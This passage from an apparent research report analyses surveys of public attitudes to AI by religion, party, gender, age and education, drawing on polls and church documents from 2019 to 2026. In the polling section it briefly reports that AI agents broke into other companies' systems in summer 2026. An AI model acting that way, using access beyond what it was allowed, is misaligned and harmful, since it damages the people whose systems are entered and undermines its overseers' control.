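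Greater exposure was associated with a greater decline in religion, and people who read about AI reported less religious conviction than those who read about other advances. The main results held after the researchers controlled for wealth and other technologies, such as electricity and telecommunications.

If they are right, religious people could be less accepting of AI even if their religion doesn't affect their views of it. Suppose that half of a population works with AI. Of these people, 40% are religious and 30% reject artificial minds. In the other half, 60% are religious and 60% reject artificial minds. Within each half, believers and nonbelievers are equally likely to reject them. Overall, 48% of believers and 42% of nonbelievers will reject them, because believers are less likely to work with AI. Researchers who didn't ask about people's work might attribute the 6-point gap to doctrine.

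The AIMS supplement partly addresses this by controlling for how often people interact with AI or read and watch things about it. But automation at work is a different kind of exposure, and someone may have lost their faith years before the survey.

Robots may not be the cause of religious decline, because places with many robots also tend to have good schools, safe streets and generous pensions. Any of these could weaken religion, and controlling for wealth may not account for them all. An industrial robot is also usually a mechanical arm in a factory, which few people would see as a source of the help they seek through prayer. Studies that follow individuals over time provide stronger evidence, but people already drifting away from religion might choose jobs that involve more technology. The experiment avoids this problem, but it measured a change in what people said just after reading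 a text, and such changes often fade.

If exposure to AI weakens religion, religious decline should have sped up when chatbots spread. But in 2025 Pew Research Center reported that the long fall in the Christian share of Americans had slowed and might have leveled off since about 2019. The American trend doesn't obviously support the idea, though AI might still be weakening religion while something else strengthens it.

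### What religious bodies teach

Official documents are evidence of what a religious body teaches, not of what its members think, but they can show whether belief in a special human status leads religious leaders to reject AI.

The Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture and education set out a Catholic position in *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025). They describe AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, because they think human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and an openness to God. They warn that putting something humans have made in God's place is idolatry. They see great potential for AI in medicine, as long as it doesn't replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them. They also take seriously the concern that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival. A Catholic who agreed with all this would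 fear AI somewhat and have little moral concern for it, but would accept it in many roles.

Pope Leo XIV's message for World Communications Day in 2026, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, focuses more on relationships. He objects to systems that simulate empathy and friendship. That objection is a reason to restrict how companies design chatbots, whether or not a machine could ever be conscious.

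American evangelicals held a similar view of human status but drew a different conclusion about fear. In 2019, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories deny that people should ever assign human worth or moral agency to technology. They expect AI to surpass many human abilities but say they do not fear the future, because they believe nothing humans create can supplant humanity as the bearers of God's image. On this view, AI cannot succeed humanity in the full sense of taking its place, so people who hold it may see little need to prevent that.

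Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism have no equivalent of the Vatican, so no document represents all their followers. In 2023, Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed appeal, and leaders of several Asian religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. Its signatories call for AI that is transparent, accountable and fair. A person could support all of it whether or not they believe machines can have minds.

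The scriptures and traditions leave more room for disagreement. According to the Quran, the spirit is a matter for God, and humans have been given little knowledge of it. A Muslim could take this as a reason to deny that engineers can create a spirit, or to be unsure whether they can. Many Hindus believe that animals, like humans, have an eternal self, so they see humans as less exceptional. In India, a robotic arm has performed the *aarti*, a ritual in which worshippers wave lamps before a deity. In a conversation with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama allowed that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the machine could serve as its physical basis.

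AIMS could not show whether ordinary believers follow these teachings. Only Protestants, Catholics, people with no religion or an unlisted one, and agnostics each made up at least 5% of its main 2024 sample. Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists therefore numbered at most about 55 each, too few for a reliable percentage. The "Protestant" category also combines Southern Baptists with members of churches that have very different views of technology.

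Some believers see AI and similar technologies as part of God's plan. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members want to use technology to extend human abilities, affirms that scientific knowledge and technological power are among the means God has ordained for humans to become more like him. The group is small and not an official body of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so it doesn't show what most Mormons think. But it is an example of how belief in a God-given human destiny can lead people to want to build radically new kinds of minds. Like the technologists Torres describes, though, they mainly hope that humans themselves will be transformed, and they could still object to a separate AI successor.

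## Testing for political divides

American Democrats and Republicans differ modestly on whether AI could destroy humanity, and considerably more on what the government should do about it. There is much less evidence on which party is more open to artificial minds. These are separate opinions, so conservatives could dislike AI and still want the government to leave it alone.

A questionnaire that averages fear of AI and support for regulation into one "opposition" score might give the same number to two people who disagree about both. For example, Walt, a hypothetical retired machinist who votes Republican, thinks AI makes people lazy and might get out of control, and he could never regard a machine as anybody's equal. But he distrusts federal regulators and expects Chinese companies to carry on if American ones stop, so he would vote against a ban. His daughter Claire, a Democrat, uses a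 chatbot all day and is less afraid of AI than he is, but she wants the federal government to test every large model as it tests drugs. She also thinks a machine might one day deserve rights.

American conservatism combines suspicion of rapid change with suspicion of government. The first is a reason to support a ban on AI and the second is a reason to oppose one, so Republicans and Democrats could give similar answers to a question about a ban for very different reasons.

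### Party differences in the 2026 polls

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by phone. From 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. That summer AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down POLITICO's mid-September survey of 2,064 adults by 2024 presidential vote. The latest figures come from an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

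| Opinion | Source | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | The Blaze | 61% | 72% |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 28% | 49% |
| AI development should pause to reduce the risks | The Blaze | 44% | 58% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 59% | 88% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 66% | 71% |
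| AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times | about half | about three-quarters |
| Unwilling to have an AI program as a boss | Quinnipiac University Poll | 78% | 84% |

Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points for all adults. Subgroup margins are available only on request, according to a methods sheet from another Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), but they can be estimated. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, the margin for Republicans would be 3.3/√0.3, or about 6 points. If as many were Democrats, the 21-point gap in strong concern would have an interval from about 13 to 29 points. The 6-point gap on AI bosses could easily be due to chance.

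If about 700 people in the POLITICO poll voted for each party's candidate, the interval for the gap on the risk to humanity would run from about 6 to 16 points. Weighting would widen it somewhat.

### Fear of AI

In the POLITICO poll, 17% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo sees little difference between the parties in the poll, but 26% of Democratic voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Republican voters. Including people who saw a moderate risk brings the gap to the 11 points shown in the table. Most voters on both sides saw at least a moderate risk.

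The gap in strong concern is nearly twice as large, but Quinnipiac's question did not mention extinction. In the same survey, 78% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so Democrats' greater concern may have been largely about jobs. The gap falls to 11 points if people who were "somewhat concerned" are also counted (89% of Democrats against 78% of Republicans).

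None of these questions asked how bad extinction would be.

### Slowing, regulating or banning it

The parties' different levels of fear probably explain only part of their disagreement about a pause. If people who see at least a moderate risk to humanity were 40 percentage points more likely than others to want a pause, the 11-point gap in fear would produce a gap of only about 4 points in support for a pause. The actual gap was 14 points.

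Views of the president may explain some of the rest, and they probably matter even more for Quinnipiac's question about regulation. It asked in March 2026 whether "the government" was doing enough, which meant Donald Trump's government, and a Democrat might say no to almost any question of this kind. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and that this skepticism was more common among Democrats. So Democrats more often want regulation but have less faith in the government to provide it. Asking the same questions under a Democratic president would show how much of the gap is about AI.

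Only 23% of Republicans told Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough, even with their own party in power. A later Quinnipiac poll, released on 30 September, found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If three in ten respondents were again Republicans, just over half of Republicans would have supported the standards even if every respondent who did not was a Republican.

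The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular choice in both parties. Democrats' second choice was regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, while Republicans' was regulation like that of software, which is presumably lighter. Neither party's top three included an immediate pause, although the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of all adults supported one.

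Rankings cannot show how far apart the parties were, because both parties could rank the same approach first even if 90% of one supported it and 60% of the other did. The margin of error was 2.2 points for the full sample and would be about 4 points for a party that made up a third of it.

Americans in both parties broadly agree that humans should stay in charge of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, including most people in both parties. Fox News reports that at least nine in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents want a human to make the final decision on any military strike that could kill people. But Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats gave more to protecting the environment. People who agree on human control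 could therefore still disagree about slowing AI development.

A poll's answer options can also affect the political divide it finds. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. A yes-or-no question about a ban would force the 47% to choose between a ban and no ban, and the Democrats and Republicans among them might choose differently.

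### Did the parties move apart during 2026?

YouGov found a 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI was advancing too quickly. By October, AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points. Democrats' answers were similar in both polls, but the Republican figure was about 16 points lower in the second. Between the two polls, Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and some Republicans may have adopted his view.

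The polls came from different organizations, so the change may not be real. One possible explanation is that AP-NORC counted independents who lean Republican as Republicans, but this would make little difference. If a quarter of the group were leaners who answered like the independents in YouGov's poll (59% of whom said "too quickly"), the Republican figure would fall only from 66% to about 64%. Differences in wording or in how the pollsters found respondents are harder to rule out. The best test would be for YouGov to ask its own question again.

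The national share who think AI is moving too fast was much steadier. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October. The comparison is rough because Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. But the break-ins and warnings clearly did not produce a huge rise. If the parties did move apart, the change may have been mostly in who holds this opinion.

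### Are conservatives more averse to AI?

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward found that more conservative people trusted AI less and were more reluctant to see it adopted. They attributed this to conservatives seeing AI as riskier. "Consequential" AI performs tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, such as driving cars or diagnosing diseases.

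Later work does not clearly confirm the result. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. After they controlled for other characteristics and beliefs, identifying as a Republican or a Democrat had no clear relationship with concern about AI or support for developing it. On their seven-point concern scale, being a Republican added 0.03 points, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.21.

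This may be an unfair test of Castelo and Ward's finding, because Palm and her colleagues also controlled for whether people thought science solves problems or creates new ones. If conservatives dislike AI because they are less optimistic about science, comparing only people who are equally optimistic would remove that political difference. Palm and her colleagues also measured party rather than ideology.

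Quinnipiac's questions about roles are closer to the 2021 study. Besides the question about AI bosses, Quinnipiac asked what people would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Fifteen percent of Republicans and 14% of Democrats would still rely solely on a human, which doesn't suggest stronger aversion on the right. In a poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that Democrats (61% unfavorable) and independents (64%) were among the groups with the most negative views of AI.

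In 2026, dislike of AI was, if anything, more common among Democrats. Castelo and Ward may still have been right about 2021. Their study came out before ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI and neither party's leaders talked about it much.

There is less evidence on artificial minds. The AIMS surveys found that political orientation predicted several attitudes, but few other polls cover the subject. The closest question in the 2025 Future of Life Institute poll was about superhuman AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Only 16% of adults wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and 47% of that group were Republicans.

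This doesn't necessarily show a strong link between the right and support for superhuman AI. If Republicans were 40% of the full sample, about 19% of them would have been bought in, compared with 14% of everyone else. Two-thirds of the bought-in group were men and 22% worked in tech, so even this small difference may have little to do with politics. Someone can also want superhuman AI because it might cure diseases, yet be horrified by the idea of it replacing us.

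### Trust, morals and party cues

Trust in scientists is one reason the right and left might differ. According to Palm and colleagues, a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues found that people who trusted AI scientists to act responsibly supported AI more, and that conservatives trusted scientists less. In Palm and colleagues' survey, each additional point on a seven-point scale of optimism about science was associated with 0.22 points more support for developing AI and 0.17 points less concern.

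These numbers are too small to produce a large party divide. If Republicans averaged half a point lower on the optimism scale, their support for AI development would be only about 0.11 points lower. Also, Palm's question was about how science affects society. Someone might believe that scientists are honest and still think their inventions do more harm than good.

Moral conservatives might object to some kinds of AI because they believe that certain boundaries, such as the one between humans and machines, should not be crossed. That belief would predict strong objections to artificial minds or robot caregivers but not to a better spam filter. Palm and her colleagues did not measure moral conservatism. The closest measure in their survey was religiosity, which was associated with more concern (0.08 points per step, or about half a point from the least to the most religious) but had no clear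 link with support for development. Four of the eight items on the concern scale were about robots as doctors, caregivers, kindergarten teachers or conscious beings, so religious people may object to such robots and still want better AI.

People may also take cues from their party's leaders, especially on subjects they rarely think about. AI may well be one of these, since few voters in Jain's poll ranked it as a top issue. Such cues would explain why Republican worry about the pace of AI seems to have fallen after Trump opposed a slowdown. Morals and trust in science change slowly, so they can't easily explain such a drop.

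Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents that Trump opposes a slowdown before asking for their view. If cues matter, Republicans who read this should become less supportive of a slowdown, and Democrats might become more supportive. Neither party had a clear lead on AI in the Fox News poll. Voters preferred Democrats to Republicans by 51% to 46%, which is within the margin of error, and 13% of Republicans preferred the Democrats.

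### Divisions within the right and the left

The American right includes some of AI's strongest promoters and fiercest opponents. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who backed Trump in 2024, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cost lives. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

In October 2025, by contrast, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the founder of The Blaze, signed a statement organized by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The institute also announced in March 2026 that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps.

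Religious conservatives only partly side with Bannon. In a May 2025 letter to Trump, the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez supported rapidly developing AI tools that cure diseases but opposed autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Vance, a Catholic, told a gathering of technology investors in March 2025 that he belonged to both the techno-optimist and the populist tribes.

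The left is also divided. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, had signed the same statement as Bannon. But Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he thought it could give the public a false sense of security. Some critics of AI companies reject the focus on extinction. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and other AI ethics researchers criticized an open letter calling for a pause, arguing that talk of hypothetical dangers distracts from the harm AI already does to workers and minorities. Someone who agreed with them could favor very strict regulation and still tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely.

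The 2025 poll hints at a similar division among ordinary Republicans. The bought-in group was nearly half Republican and mostly male. But 31% of Republican women and 29% of conservatives trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with about a fifth of all adults. Averaging the responses of all Republicans would hide both groups.

### Does the American pattern hold elsewhere?

There is little evidence on whether these attitudes divide along political lines. Right-wing voters in Britain named AI somewhat more often as a likely cause of extinction, but this may be because respondents could give only three answers.

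Britain would be a good place to separate the effects of ideology and party cues on attitudes toward AI, because its Labour government has promoted AI as a source of growth. If right-wing ideology makes people less worried about AI, Conservative voters should worry less than Labour voters. If people follow their own party's leaders, Labour voters might worry less. The two explanations predict much the same thing in the United States in 2026.

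The left-right scale also changes meaning between countries. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) compared survey data from 99 countries and found that traditional cultural views went with left-wing economic views more often than with right-wing ones. The two kinds of conservatism go together more reliably in the United States than in most countries.

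Suppose each step toward free-market views lowers support for banning artificial minds by 0.3 points, and each step toward traditional values raises it by 0.2. An American who is two steps to the right on both would score 0.2 points below a centrist. A Polish voter who is just as traditional, but one step to the left on the economy because she wants generous state pensions, would score 0.7 points above a centrist. Both might call themselves right-wing. A study that compared right with left in the two countries would find opposite results, even though each value had the same effect in both.

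Left and right are even harder to identify in China. Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2018), in *China's Ideological Spectrum*, found that people there who favored authoritarian rule tended to be nationalistic, socially traditional and in favor of state control of the economy, while people who favored democracy were more likely to support free markets. Neither group clearly matches the American right. Researchers would do better to ask separately about markets, tradition, trust in the government and trust in scientists, and to see which of these goes with each opinion about AI.

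## Measuring gender, age and education gaps

In surveys about AI, women tend to worry more than men, and older people more than younger people. Less educated people often worry more than graduates, but this gap reverses on some questions. These gaps are mostly in worry about AI in everyday life. Few researchers have compared these groups' views on whether AI could end humanity, and none of the studies below compared their views on how bad extinction would be or whether they would accept AI successors.

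### Gaps in 25 countries

*Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a Pew survey of adults in 25 countries. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

- Gender: in some countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were.
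- Age: in most countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely to be mainly concerned than people aged 18 to 34. In Greece the figures were 59% and 18%.
- Education: in about half of the countries, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned.

If about 500 men and 500 women answered in the UK, the interval for the 15-point gender gap runs from about 9 to 21 points. But Pew chose to highlight the UK and Greece, so their gaps are probably larger than most. In the United States, the age gap was fairly small.

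The question also combines two feelings. A woman who is slightly worried about AI and not at all excited counts as "more concerned than excited", while a man who is very worried and very excited counts as "equally" both. Part of the British gap could therefore come from men's greater excitement rather than women's greater worry.

In many of the countries, older people were also less likely to answer, and in several, less educated people were too. Suppose that in both education groups, half of those who answer are mainly concerned, but 30% of the less educated group and 5% of graduates don't answer. If the pollster includes non-respondents in the total, 35% of the less educated group and about 48% of graduates will be counted as mainly concerned. Uneven non-response can therefore create a gap, or hide a real one in the opposite direction.

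### The same groups in 2018

Some of these gaps existed more than four years before ChatGPT. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They asked about support for developing AI and, separately, for developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

| | Support developing AI | Support developing high-level machine intelligence |
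|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 39% |
| Women | 35% | 25% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | 47% |
| Household income below $30,000 | 33% | 24% |
| Programming experience | 58% | 45% |
| No programming experience | 31% | 23% |

Support for AI was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with a high school education or less. Younger adults were also more supportive than older adults. The gender, age and education gaps each remained after Zhang and Dafoe controlled for the other characteristics, so women were less supportive of AI than men with similar incomes, education and programming experience.

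The pattern changed when Zhang and Dafoe compared people with the same level of support for AI. College graduates were then *more* opposed to high-level machine intelligence, and people aged 73 or over were more in favor of it, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the same Center for the Governance of AI report. A graduate in 2018 might have welcomed better translation software but disliked the idea of a machine that could do nearly everyone's job.

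### Why the education gap can reverse

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found a similar reversal in July 2025, when it asked 1,005 American adults how AI would change 12 human capacities by 2035, including empathy, creativity and the willingness to think deeply. More educated people were more likely to expect mostly negative effects. The center calls this striking because educated people are usually more positive about new technology.

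This doesn't directly contradict Pew, because less educated people were more concerned in only about half of Pew's countries, and Elon surveyed just one country. But even within one country, the direction of the education gap can depend on the question, as an earlier Elon poll showed. In 2023, Americans with a college degree were more likely than those with a high school education or less to expect AI to harm privacy, elections and civility. They were also more likely to expect mostly positive effects on daily work tasks (46% versus 21%), according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Patterns in the poll data*. The same people gave both sets of answers, so differences between samples can't explain the reversal.

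Differences in what the pollsters ask about probably explain why their results differ. A teacher may be glad that a chatbot drafts her worksheets and still fear that her pupils will never learn to write. She might think of the worksheets when Pew asks about daily life, but she would think of her pupils when reading Elon's list. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), 53% of Americans expected AI to have mostly negative effects on people's willingness to think deeply about complex ideas. People who spent years in education may value that capacity more, or depend on it more for their income.

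In *Public fears about the impact of AI systems* (2025), Lee Rainie, director of the Imagining the Digital Future Center, suggested that educated people may have begun to worry about losing white-collar jobs, though the survey did not investigate the cause. Zhang and Dafoe's result suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, since graduates already had particular doubts about very capable machines in 2018. Elon could test Rainie's idea by repeating its 2023 question about work tasks. If he is right, the graduates' 25-point lead in optimism should have shrunk.

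Uneven non-response may contribute here too. In the 2025 survey, 10% to 15% of respondents answered "I don't know" for each capacity. If less educated people gave that answer more often, a smaller share of them would say they expect harm, even if opinions were the same in both groups. This can't plausibly explain the gap on work tasks, because the share of less educated people with an opinion would have to be less than half the share among graduates.

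### Everyday worry and the end of humanity

Because everyday worry about AI is only indirect evidence of belief in extinction, gaps in one tell us little about gaps in the other.

The open-ended question that Elsey and Moss asked Britons in 2024 is one of the few sources on attitudes toward extinction. Men were slightly overrepresented among the 9% who named AI as a likely cause of extinction, but the difference was so small that it may not be real. Education made no clear difference either. The age effect that Elsey and Moss report is for climate change, which older people named less often.

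Only 9% of people named AI, so we shouldn't expect a 15-point gender gap. But if women had been about one and a half times as likely as men to name it, the same ratio as for being mainly concerned about AI in Pew's British sample, about 11% of women and 7% of men would have done so. Elsey and Moss found a tendency in the opposite direction. The comparison is rough because people could give only three answers, and men named nuclear weapons more often than women and climate change less often.

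*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their concern about 16 issues, including a superintelligence that gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity. Half of them also read a longer description warning that such a superintelligence could end all life on earth. On average across the 16 issues, women were slightly more concerned than men, and there was no clear difference by age or education. Travis M. reports no notable link between concern about superintelligence specifically and gender, age or education.

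"Notable" here means a correlation above 0.15. In a sample that is half women, a correlation just below that corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between women and men, so a small but real gender gap could have gone unreported. The participants were also a convenience sample.

A larger study, *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, found such a gap. Women scored 3.10 and men 2.95 on fear of a revolt by machines, with an interval for the difference from 0.01 to 0.29. The effect size is small, at about 0.12. The study also compared men and women on nine kinds of anxiety, so one result this close to the threshold for statistical significance could be due to chance. Men scored higher on fear of being replaced at work and on anxiety about interacting with AI. Even among the same respondents, then, whether women or men were more anxious depended on the kind of anxiety.

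Some writers have claimed that it is mainly men who fear an AI catastrophe. Zhang and Dafoe mention the psychologist Steven Pinker, who linked this to evolutionary psychology, and the researcher Kate Crawford, who argued that privileged men were free to overlook more immediate harms such as biased algorithms. Women's lower support for high-level machine intelligence is only indirect evidence against this claim, because they may have been thinking of jobs. In the same survey, 12% of Americans thought the outcome could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, but the chapter doesn't break this figure down by gender.

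A US poll of about 3,000 people could show whether men and women differ in how often they expect extinction from AI, provided the pollsters published the results by gender. If 27% of people expect it, as in Jain's 2026 poll of voters, a sample that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

### Testing explanations for the gender gap

Several differences between men and women could explain women's greater everyday worry. To explain much of it, a characteristic has to differ considerably between men and women and also make a considerable difference to worry:

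*part of the gap explained = (difference between women and men in the characteristic) × (effect of the characteristic on worry)*

Suppose women are 10 percentage points more likely than men to avoid gambles, and people who avoid gambles are 20 points more likely than others to be mainly concerned about AI. Avoiding gambles would then explain 2 points of the gender gap in concern, or about an eighth of the gap in Britain.

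**Risk aversion.** In November 2023, the political scientists Beatrice Magistro and Sophie Borwein and their colleagues surveyed 3,049 people in the United States and Canada. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities (The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*). Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38 (NDTV's *Why women are more wary of artificial intelligence than men*). Both averages are below the midpoint, so even women leaned slightly toward disagreeing. Euronews (2026) reports that women were about 11% more likely than men to say the risks outweighed the benefits, but the 11% is how much higher the women's average rating was. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 2.5, the gap would be about 0.2 standard deviations.

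To measure risk aversion, the researchers offered a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both are worth $1,000 on average, so someone who takes the guaranteed money does so to avoid risk. Women took it more often than men.

The study also included an experiment that varied the probability that AI would have a net positive effect on the workforce. As the probability fell, women's support for adopting AI fell more sharply than men's, according to PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, says women were more skeptical only when the economic outcome was uncertain. The experiment is better evidence than the lottery question, because changing the odds doesn't change a respondent's job, education or experience with AI. A general dislike of technology should have made women less supportive than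 men even when the benefits were certain.

The evidence that women worry more than men about extinction is weak, even though we would expect them to if risk aversion works the same way for catastrophes. This may be because people weigh a risk to their own income differently from a remote risk to everyone, or because the extinction studies are too small or use the wrong questions.

**Exposure to job loss.** Zhang and Dafoe suggested that groups whose jobs are easier to automate might support AI less, and cited an OECD analysis that included women among those groups. Magistro and her colleagues found that greater exposure to AI-related risks helped explain the gender gap. But Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs at risk from automation and in jobs likely to benefit from AI. Exposure therefore can't explain the gap by itself, though it could contribute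 if more women than men have vulnerable jobs. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found more anxiety about job replacement among men, which is also evidence against job loss as the main reason for the gap.

In Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, Magistro calls risk "a key part of the puzzle," which leaves room for other factors. If controlling for the lottery answers reduced the 0.49-point gender gap to 0.39, for example, risk aversion would account for about a fifth of it. That share might not apply in other countries or to opinions about extinction.

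**Use of AI.** *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analyzed a British government survey of 9,172 people in 2023 and 2024. In it, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least weekly for personal purposes. Even if no weekly user was mainly concerned about AI and everyone else was, this difference would produce a gender gap of only 5.4 points, about a third of the one Pew found in Britain. If weekly use lowered the share of people mainly concerned by a more realistic 30 points, the difference in use would explain 1.6 points of the gap. Use of AI has grown since 2024, so these estimates may now be too low.

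Worry may also reduce AI use, rather than use reducing worry. Stephany and Duszynski found the widest gender gaps in use among people who worried about AI's effects on society, particularly mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with strong concerns, the gap exceeded 45 percentage points. They argue that women who avoid AI may be responding reasonably to real harms, so it would be a mistake to assume that trying it would stop them worrying.

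**Knowledge.** *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* found that women also report knowing less about AI than men do. These are self-ratings, and men may simply be more confident. In the Clearer Thinking survey, self-reported knowledge did not predict concern, and women were still slightly more concerned after Travis M. controlled for it. Giving people longer descriptions of the dangers made no clear difference either. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it (39% in South Korea, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little), but people who are excited about something also tend to read more about it.

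In Castelo and Ward's 2021 study, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, men saw less risk than women in driverless cars, medical diagnosis by AI, and AI in general. Gender was also related to trust in AI. But distrusting AI and thinking it risky are close to being the same attitude, so trust in AI doesn't explain the gender gap in perceived risk very well. Trust in the companies that build AI, or in the government that regulates it, would be a more informative explanation to test.

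### The white male effect

Women's greater worry may have little to do with AI in particular, since similar gaps exist for other technologies. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2015 report finding that American women were more likely than men to consider genetically modified food unsafe and to oppose fracking and new nuclear power plants.

Risk researchers call a related pattern the "white male effect". In 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz compared how white and nonwhite American men and women rated health and environmental risks. White men gave lower ratings than the other three groups, which were much closer to one another. The difference came largely from about 30% of the white men, who considered the risks very low. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than other people, and to trust institutions and experts more.

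Two possible explanations involve status rather than biology. One is that white men have more control over dangerous technologies and benefit more from them. The other, which Dan Kahan and his colleagues proposed in 2007, is that some white men dismiss certain risks because taking them seriously would threaten roles and values that matter to their identity.

If the effect applies to AI, the gender gap should be much larger among white people than among others. Suppose 60% of a country's people are white, and 35% of white men and 50% of everyone else are mainly concerned about AI. Overall, 41% of men and 50% of women would be mainly concerned, a 9-point gender gap, even though nonwhite men and women would hold identical views.

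The available evidence doesn't fit this pattern well. In Elon's 2023 poll, white Americans were generally *more* likely than Black Americans to expect AI to do more harm than good, for instance to privacy and elections. Black respondents were particularly likely to be unsure, which may explain some of the difference. Also, Castelo and Ward found that conservatives saw more risk in AI, whereas the unworried white men in the older research were unusually conservative.

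Neither result rules out the effect, because neither compares white men with the other three groups. An average for white Americans combines white men and white women, and it could be high even if a large minority of the men saw no risk. To test for the effect, pollsters would need to report all four groups separately and show how many people in each chose the lowest level of concern.

### Age, cohort and period

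The 41-point age gap in Greece could be an age effect, where people become more wary of new technology as they get older. It could also be a cohort effect, where Greeks born before about 1975 have been wary all their lives because they grew up without computers. Today's young Greeks would be more worried in 2055 if it is an age effect, but not if it is a cohort effect. A single survey can't distinguish the two because the older respondents are also the ones born earlier.

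Internet use could help explain a cohort effect, but it probably doesn't account for the whole age gap in Greece. Among Greeks who are online almost constantly, 20% are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those who are online less often. If age mattered only because young people are online more, the age gap would be at most 32 points, even if every young Greek and no older Greek were online almost constantly. The actual gap is 41 points.

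A period effect is a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time. In the United States, the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center (2026)). People aged only about a year between the first two surveys, and few entered or left the adult population, so the 14-point rise must be almost entirely a period effect, unless Pew changed how it ran the surveys.

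The share of Americans under 30 who were mainly concerned about AI rose even more, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026 (TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, 2026). Among adults aged 30 to 49, the share was 51% in 2026 (Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, 2026). Adults under 30 are now about as concerned as people in their 30s and 40s and people over 64 (Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026).

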